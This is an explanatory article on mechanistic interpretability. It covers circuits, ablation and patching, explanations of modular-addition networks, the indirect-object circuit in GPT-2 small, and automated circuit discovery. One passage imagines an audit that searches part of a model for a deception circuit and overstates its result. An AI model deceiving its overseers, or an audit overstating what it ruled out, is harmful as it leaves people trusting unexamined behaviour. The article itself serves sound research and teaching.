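# The cost and difficulty of explaining how a neural network behaves in a narrow domain

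## What explaining a network's behaviour involves

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them a little at a time until the program's outputs fit its training examples. Anyone who has the numbers can run the network, but explaining how it gets from an input to an output is a separate task, which belongs to the field of mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanism it produces.

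Much of the detailed work deals with a narrow domain, meaning a limited, stated set of inputs and outputs, such as one kind of sentence, one board game or one medical test. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal steps by which the network turns input into output in that domain. Researchers test the explanation by changing those steps. The cost depends heavily on exactly what the person commissioning the explanation asks for.

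### The parts of a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the network runs. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and they differ from input to input. The network computes in *layers*, each of which takes activations from the layer before. A *neuron* is a unit within a layer. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero.

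Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and a constant of −1. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Those three numbers specify the neuron completely, and the explanation of its behaviour is that it computes AND. Working this out from the numbers takes a few seconds. But networks in practical use have millions or billions of weights, and nobody knows beforehand which of them work together.

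The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each token's position, called the residual stream. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. Blocks of neurons, called MLPs, then transform the activations at each position separately. Heads and MLPs both add their results to the residual stream, so its state is a plain sum:

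state after layer L = initial encoding of the token + everything the heads and MLPs in layers 1 to L have added

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats this sum as central because it lets a researcher separate one part's contribution from the others. This separation is limited because each part computes its contribution from the outputs of earlier parts, so changing an early head also changes what every later part contributes.

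### Why having the numbers is not enough

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook define opacity as not knowing about the elements of a system that matter for someone's purpose. By that definition, a network can be opaque even if its weights are published, and it can be more opaque to a safety inspector than to a casual user.

One example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. Researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. A tool that highlights the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why the label influences CLIP more than the apple does. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and written words, and this finding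 made the error easy to explain and predict.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as better control. Running the network also predicts its output, but only for one input at a time. An explanation is worth the effort when it predicts behaviour on inputs that nobody has run.

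### Features, circuits and the "Zoom In" essay

Much of the current vocabulary comes from an essay of March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, then all at OpenAI, proposed to study networks as biologists study cells, one small piece at a time, and worked mainly on the image classifier InceptionV1. They made three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, that is, to weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.
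- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks (universality).

They called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In an early layer of InceptionV1, for instance, a family of neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. Artificial images of curves activated each neuron only near the expected orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one started. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the result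 behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that the neurons might also respond to something else in rare cases, and that they did not know the role of many smaller weights.

A *circuit* is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheel detections at the bottom of its field of view with window detections at the top. The wheel, window and car features and the weights between them form a circuit.

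The next layer is harder to explain, because the network has no pure car neuron there and spreads the car feature across several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. It produces *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues, so the parts engineers built into the network are often poor units for explaining it.

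Some of these claims have held up better than others. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite a fair number of counterexamples. Olah and colleagues themselves called their evidence for universality anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, that recurred in different image models.

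### Ablation and activation patching

Observing what activates a neuron yields a correlation. To test whether a part of the network causes a behaviour, researchers intervene on that part. A standard small example is the sequence A B C A B, which a language model should continue with C. Barez and colleagues describe how a two-layer transformer without MLPs does this. At each position, an attention head in the first layer records the preceding token, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". A head in the second layer, known as an induction head, starts from the final B, finds the position with that information and raises the score of C, the token at that position.

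*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a part, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measuring what changes. If the account above is right, ablating the first head leaves the induction head with nothing to match, so the network should fail to predict C.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the second sequence is A B D A B, where the right continuation is D. The researcher runs the network on both sequences, then repeats the second run with the induction head's final output copied in from the first. The output measure is the score for C minus the score for D. Suppose this is +3 on the first sequence, −3 on the second, and +1 on the second after the patch. The patch has then recovered (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or two thirds, of the difference between the runs. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio becomes unreliable when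 the two unpatched runs score almost the same, and that in practice it can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

Redundancy complicates both methods. Several pathways can often produce the same behaviour, so a small drop in performance after an ablation does not prove that the ablated part was unused.

### Stating the job before starting

Before examining the network's internals, researchers need to write down three things: the inputs, the output measure and the standard the explanation has to meet. In the example above, the inputs might be blocks of twenty random tokens, each block appearing twice in a row. The output measure might be the score of the correct next token minus the score of a specified wrong one.

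The main decision about inputs is whether to explain the network's behaviour on one prompt or on a whole set. An explanation of one prompt may not hold for the next. Averaging over a dataset removes the peculiarities of single examples, but it can hide a minority of cases that the network handles differently. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single output token, and Barez and colleagues describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a continuing difficulty. It is therefore much harder to explain how a model writes a medical report than to explain why it outputs "positive" rather than "negative".

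The written statement also limits what anyone can claim afterwards. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and announces that it found no circuit for deception, even though one could be in the other 70%. They say the team should report exactly where it looked, for example only among the connections with the top 10% of importance scores.

### Four standards

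An explanation can aim at any of four standards, here in rising order of what it claims.

| Standard | What the researcher hands over | For the sequence A B C A B |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for one decision | The inputs or internal steps behind a single output | "C, because C followed B earlier in this sequence" |
| A circuit on stated inputs | A subset of parts that reproduces the behaviour across a dataset | The two heads, with a figure for how much of the behaviour they reproduce |
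| A full algorithm | Every step, precisely enough to predict the output on any input in the domain | A procedure that gives the network's answer for any repeated sequence, mistakes included |
| A guarantee | A proof that performance does not fall below a stated level | "At least 90% correct over all such sequences" |

Explanations of single decisions are the easiest to produce, and ready-made tools can generate them. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which input features mattered for a given classification. Counterfactual explanations describe what change in the input would have led to a different result. Kästner and Crook accept that both are useful but argue that no number of such results explains how the system works as a whole. These explanations can also be unreliable. Methods that rank inputs by influence can disagree about the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues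 cite work in which some of these methods proved insensitive to the model's weights. An explanation that stays the same when the weights change cannot be describing what the network learned.

Researchers usually test a circuit for necessity (ablating it damages the behaviour) and sufficiency (it reproduces the behaviour when they disable the rest of the network). *Faithfulness* is the general term for how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does on the stated inputs. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, but they cite no study, so the range is best read as experienced researchers' rule of thumb. Anyone given such a circuit should ask about the behaviour it leaves unexplained, since rare and awkward inputs may depend on parts of the network outside the circuit.

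Published accounts of a network's full algorithm have sometimes turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of ordinary arithmetic. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts had left something out.

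A guarantee depends less on trusting anyone's interpretation. Olah and colleagues observed that statements about the behaviour of small enough circuits become questions of mathematics, which makes proofs about performance possible. But a guarantee does not always require understanding, because if the domain is small enough, running the network on every possible input establishes its accuracy without explaining its behaviour.

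### Four costs

Of the resources an explanation requires, early work reports *researcher time* most plainly. Olah and colleagues describe spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and say they had still only begun to understand one vision model. Kästner and Crook want more of this work, but accept that it may take far more time and labour than building tools that explain single decisions.

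The amount of *computing* depends on how many interventions the method requires. One automated method, ACDC, tests a network's connections one at a time, using one run for each. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. For 10,000 connections and one pair of inputs, ACDC takes 10,000 runs, compared with three passes for edge attribution patching. However, the faster method is an approximation and can miss effects that arise from several parts together.

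*Lost model quality* occurs when someone changes a model to make it easier to understand. Barez and colleagues describe transformers trained with most weights forced to zero. These transformers have much smaller circuits but generally perform worse on the task.

*Upkeep* is the work of revising an explanation after the model changes. An explanation describes one set of weights, and a later update can alter the mechanism without any visible change in test scores. How much of the work has to be redone depends largely on universality, the degree to which the same circuits form in different models. If the same circuits keep forming, old findings make a new model easier to explain. If they mostly do not, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

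Researchers can also set the cost of explaining a model against the cost of training it, which gives a cost ratio.

### What researchers have explained so far

The survey by Barez and colleagues covers methods up to mid-2026, and its examples of explanations are less complete for larger models. Since 2024, researchers have extracted millions of features from the largest models. They can also draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which learned features influenced which others on one prompt. These graphs only approximately meet the standard of giving a reason for one decision, because the usual method replaces the model's MLPs with an imitation that is easier to interpret.

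Researchers have identified circuits in general-purpose language models for a handful of narrow tasks, including comparing two numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and choosing the right name as the recipient in a sentence about two people. Even the mechanism for continuing a repeated sequence, which is simple in two-layer models, becomes more complicated in larger models with MLPs. Proponents of complete understanding concede that current tools fall far short of it.

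Researchers have explained whole algorithms in small networks that learned one task: modular addition, integer addition or group operations. Even in networks this small, the algorithms were not obvious. People would do modular addition with simple carries, but the small transformer that Sharkey and colleagues cite had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only after the fact.

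## Working out a small network completely: modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. With modulus 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder after dividing 9 by 7. People who want to explain a whole network often use this task as a test because it has a finite list of inputs, each input has one right answer, and the mathematics is completely known.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published the best-known explanation of how a network does modular addition, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network represents each number as a list of 128 activations, called its embedding, which is learned during training. From its dimensions, the network has roughly 227,000 weights. It reads a, b and an equals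 sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network, since its training accuracy had already been perfect for thousands of passes.

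### From numbers to waves

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as a and b changed. The discrete Fourier transform, a standard tool for studying such patterns, rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the list. Most lists need many waves, but the network's embeddings had only six frequencies of noticeable size out of a possible 56. Later parts of the network relied on five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

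From this and from the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm, writing w for 2πk/113:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points by adding their angles:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
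3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies, giving each frequency its own weight α:
   score(c) ≈ Σ α cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term is largest when c is the correct answer. The network needs no separate step for the wrapping, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

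Step 2 is the awkward one because it requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. According to Nanda and colleagues, attention makes this possible because a head multiplies the information it carries by an attention weight, and both depend on the inputs. They found that two of the four heads did this, each at one frequency, and that the other two only amplified the waves from the embedding.

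### One sum by hand

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with frequencies 1 and 2 counting equally. At frequency 1, each number is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, further round the circle than the one before. So 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities in step 2 give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

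sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

The point with these coordinates is at 102.9 degrees, which is two steps round the circle and therefore the position of 2. Steps 3 and 4 then give these scores:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
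| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone would pick the right answer, but with a lead of only 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 1.60. Additional frequencies matter much more with modulus 113. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, which puts it far behind the correct answer.

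### The tests and their results

Some of the tests measured how well the formulas fit. The formula in step 4 explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the waves that the output weights read from the neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

In other tests, the researchers changed the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers more probability. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability results in a loss of about 4.7.

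| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the predicted waves in a + b in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
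| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also made performance much worse. Deleting the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation improved performance slightly, which suggests that they contributed only noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results. Each used three or four frequencies, but which ones varied between networks.

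The explanation also accounted for the late jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved versions of the network would do with only the five final frequencies. The network spent the first 1,400 passes memorising. The wave circuit then grew until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay, a part of the training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. Researchers could not use these measurements to forecast when a jump would come. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and used this account to predict two further effects, which experiments confirmed.

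### The clock and the pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that did the same task differently. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the angle-adding method the *clock* algorithm. They trained two transformers, this time with modulus 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. The second network also learned modular addition, even though constant attention cannot multiply one input by another.

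It used what the authors called the *pizza* algorithm. The network places a and b on a circle as before, then takes the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line. That requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. At each frequency, the two algorithms give these scores:

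clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm weak when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. At frequency 1, the clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 for either sum, whereas the pizza algorithm gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. At frequency 2, the pizza scores are 0.62 and 0.90, so the second circle compensates for the low score of 6 + 3 on the first.

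Zhong and colleagues saw the same thing in the trained network. Its accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three. For a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network with ordinary attention was still 100% accurate with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes, and saw a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these for later study.

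Most of the earlier tests would probably not have distinguished a pizza network from a clock network, because both depend on a few frequencies and end with waves in a + b − c. Removing frequencies shows which ones a network needs, but little about how it combines them.

### Conflicting accounts of group composition

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two of them means doing one after the other.

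Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single explanation for every group. A *representation* assigns a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller representations. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are the waves described above. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that networks multiply matrices of this kind whatever the group, and that the trigonometric method is a special case.

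*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different mechanism in networks trained on S5 and its six-object counterpart, S6. It relies on *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, one coset in S5 contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. A neuron's inputs cancel out when the answer belongs to that neuron's coset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the coset. Stander and colleagues also warn that researchers should treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

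Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the network does the multiplication. The coset account was consistent with many settings of the weights, some of which would perform badly.

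In their own account, each circuit uses a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, and has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. This explained why networks in the earlier results learned one representation of S5 much more often than another of the same dimension. The common one needs at least five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

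Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on S5 and tried to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy from each explanation, a method known as compact proofs. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, while their own guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism, and the results again appeared to support the coset explanation, so the interventions had been weak evidence for it.

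### Claims of a single algorithm

By 2025, researchers had published several incompatible explanations of very similar networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that these explanations all describe one algorithm at different levels of detail. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is on both lists.

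They say each frequency in a network produces a rough list of this kind. The same happens in the sum worked by hand above, where frequency 1 gives positive values to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, and only 2 is on both lists.

The theory also predicts how many frequencies are enough. Let n be the modulus, and let δ be the required lead of the right answer over every wrong one, as a share of the maximum score. Then m randomly chosen frequencies achieve that lead with probability at least ρ if

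m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a lead of one tenth and a probability of one half, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with their main design each used three to five. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

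Under this account, clocks and pizzas could still be different versions of the same general procedure. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and claimed that clocks do not arise in ordinary training at all. They downloaded one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, the summed inputs to such a group formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions captured over 99% of their variation. They also compared 703 trained models and found that those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with constant attention.

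If the two unifying papers are right, the 2023 explanation is correct about the waves and the final scoring formula, but the angle addition in step 2 does not happen as described. I would treat the question as open. The two papers share their lead authors, the central theorem assumes that each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, and the comparison of the 703 models covers only networks with a single hidden layer. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered.

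*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026) covers arbitrary finite groups and claims to prove that training leads to representations of the kind Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had described.

### Why known mathematics did not settle it

A researcher who knows the mathematics of a task can work out the right answers, but can't tell from the mathematics which of many correct procedures a network has learned. Clock and pizza networks can both reach 100% accuracy, so testing their answers alone would not distinguish them. The mathematics did help researchers find the waves, because Fourier analysis was a ready-made tool for doing so.

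Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis "required significant amounts of manual effort". According to their list of contributions, one author found the periodic patterns in a stripped-down version of the network, another worked out the algorithm from the weights, and two more ran or analysed experiments with other starting weights and designs. Much of the later effort went into such experiments, because the disagreements appeared when researchers changed the attention, the depth or the group. Anyone commissioning an explanation should therefore say whether it has to hold for one trained network or for every network of the same design. Wu and colleagues kept the design and the task fixed, and their explanation still failed on about half the networks.

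### AlgZoo: tiny networks without an explanation

*AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

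| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About one error in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

By ARC's unusual standard, an explanation has to let you deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, and the estimate should be at least as good as one from running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. For the ten-weight network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network acts as a linear function and checked each region. The error rate it calculated this way was very close to the measured one. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach fails for the network with 432 weights.

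There, ARC looked for the role of each neuron instead. One neuron holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one, and others track the largest number with one position left out. These roles account for five of the 16 neurons, and most of the remaining 11 have too many strong connections to separate in the same way. ARC used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy, higher than the trained network. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

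The unexplained network has 432 weights, about one five-hundredth as many as the one that Nanda and colleagues studied. Different standards account for part of the contrast, since nobody required the 2023 explanation to produce an accuracy estimate that included its approximation errors. Even so, large language models can easily perform the smaller network's task, and ARC would regard an estimate for that network that matched random sampling as a major research breakthrough.

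## Tracing one behaviour inside a language model

A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, unlike a network trained only on modular addition, so anyone explaining one of its behaviours must first find the parts that produce it. In the best-known attempt, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

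### The task

In the indirect object identification task, the model has to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Every name was a single token, so the model could produce it in one step.

The main output measure was the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

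This measure leaves out every other word the model might predict. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, presumably because the right name has to beat all other tokens there. The explanation below covers only how the model chooses between two names, not why it predicts a name at all.

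### One sentence through the circuit

An attention head computes three lists of numbers at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and copies values mostly from the positions that match best. Researchers say the head *attends* to those positions.

For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues describe these steps:

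1. At "went", the word after the first John, two *previous-token heads* record that the preceding word was John.
2. At the second John, two *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first John and record its position. Two induction heads use the record from step 1 to attend to "went", and so supply the same position by another route.
3. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second John. They pass on the name John and, more importantly, the position of the first John.
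4. Also at "to", these signals enter the queries of three *name-mover heads* and steer them away from John. The name movers attend mainly to Mary and raise the score of that name.

Together, the steps find the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

Two *negative name movers* work against the rule by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty in training when the model is wrong. Eight *backup name movers* matter mostly when the regular name movers are missing. These heads bring the total to 23. The full circuit has 26, or 18% of the model's 144 heads.

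### How they found it

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using *path patching*. They paired each sentence with a partner that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the partner had no right answer. Then they ran the model on the original sentence while replacing one head's output with its output on the partner sentence. They made this replacement only along routes to a chosen destination that bypassed other heads, though the routes could pass through MLPs. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the head had been sending useful information to that destination.

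The researchers first patched the paths from attention heads to the final scores. Patching three heads caused a large drop, and patching two others caused a large rise. The first three attended to the right name with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

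The researchers next used path patching on the queries of these name movers and identified the four S-inhibition heads. In a third round, they patched paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information from this last group lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

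When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads had taken over. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A researcher who removes one part at a time would miss the backup heads, since they become important only after other heads are removed.

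### Three scores for the circuit

To measure *faithfulness*, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, but left all the MLPs in place. The logit difference was then 3.10 instead of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but the model could not do the task with all of them removed, and their role remains unexplained.

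*Completeness* requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the gap between the circuit and the model was small. But when they chose heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, most of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed its hardest test. The sets of heads chosen this way usually had no obvious meaning.

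*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one setting. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads to knock out first. Removing the head after that changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original size. This threshold is low, and some heads barely exceeded it.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 rather than 0.46. But it matched the full model less closely when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete explanation, and faithfulness scores also depend on how they are measured.

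The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model depends on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues split the example into two sentences and put a third between them that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model made this error 0.4% of the time. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second Mary, which their account does not cover.

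### Testing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the time-consuming part of this work. Researchers first choose the prompts, the output measure and the units to study, such as heads or single neurons. The ACDC algorithm then repeatedly patches the model and discards the parts that the behaviour does not depend on.

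ACDC tests the connections between a model's parts, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and runs the model. It then measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. For example, if the threshold is 0.0575 and the divergence so far is 0.20, ACDC deletes a connection that raises the divergence to 0.23 but keeps one that raises it to 0.30.

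With this threshold and 50 sentences about two names, ACDC took 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It found nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit, but missed the negative name movers. At a much lower threshold, it kept 443 of the model's 32,923 connections and found the negative name movers, but it also included some heads that the manual study had not listed. Larger runs sometimes took several hours.

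ACDC's results depended heavily on the choice of output measure. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated connections in the manual circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.87 with the KL divergence but only 0.59 with the logit difference. On a different task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, one run kept 68 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found.

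The manual circuits used as the standard in these comparisons are not entirely correct. On the 50 sentences, the manual circuit for indirect objects had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the whole model. After running ACDC, people also still have to work out what each remaining head does.

### Estimating all connections at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate:

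change in output measure ≈ (corrupted activation − original activation) × gradient

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes. If a connection carries several activations, the method adds up the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The method then ranks the connections by the size of their estimated effect and keeps the top ones.

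The next table compares the number of passes. The Chinchilla row counts connections the same way for a model with 80 layers of 64 heads each.

| | ACDC | Edge attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one pair of prompts | 32,923 | 3 |
| GPT-2 small, 50 pairs | 1,646,150 | 150 |
| Chinchilla, one pair | About 40 million | 3 |

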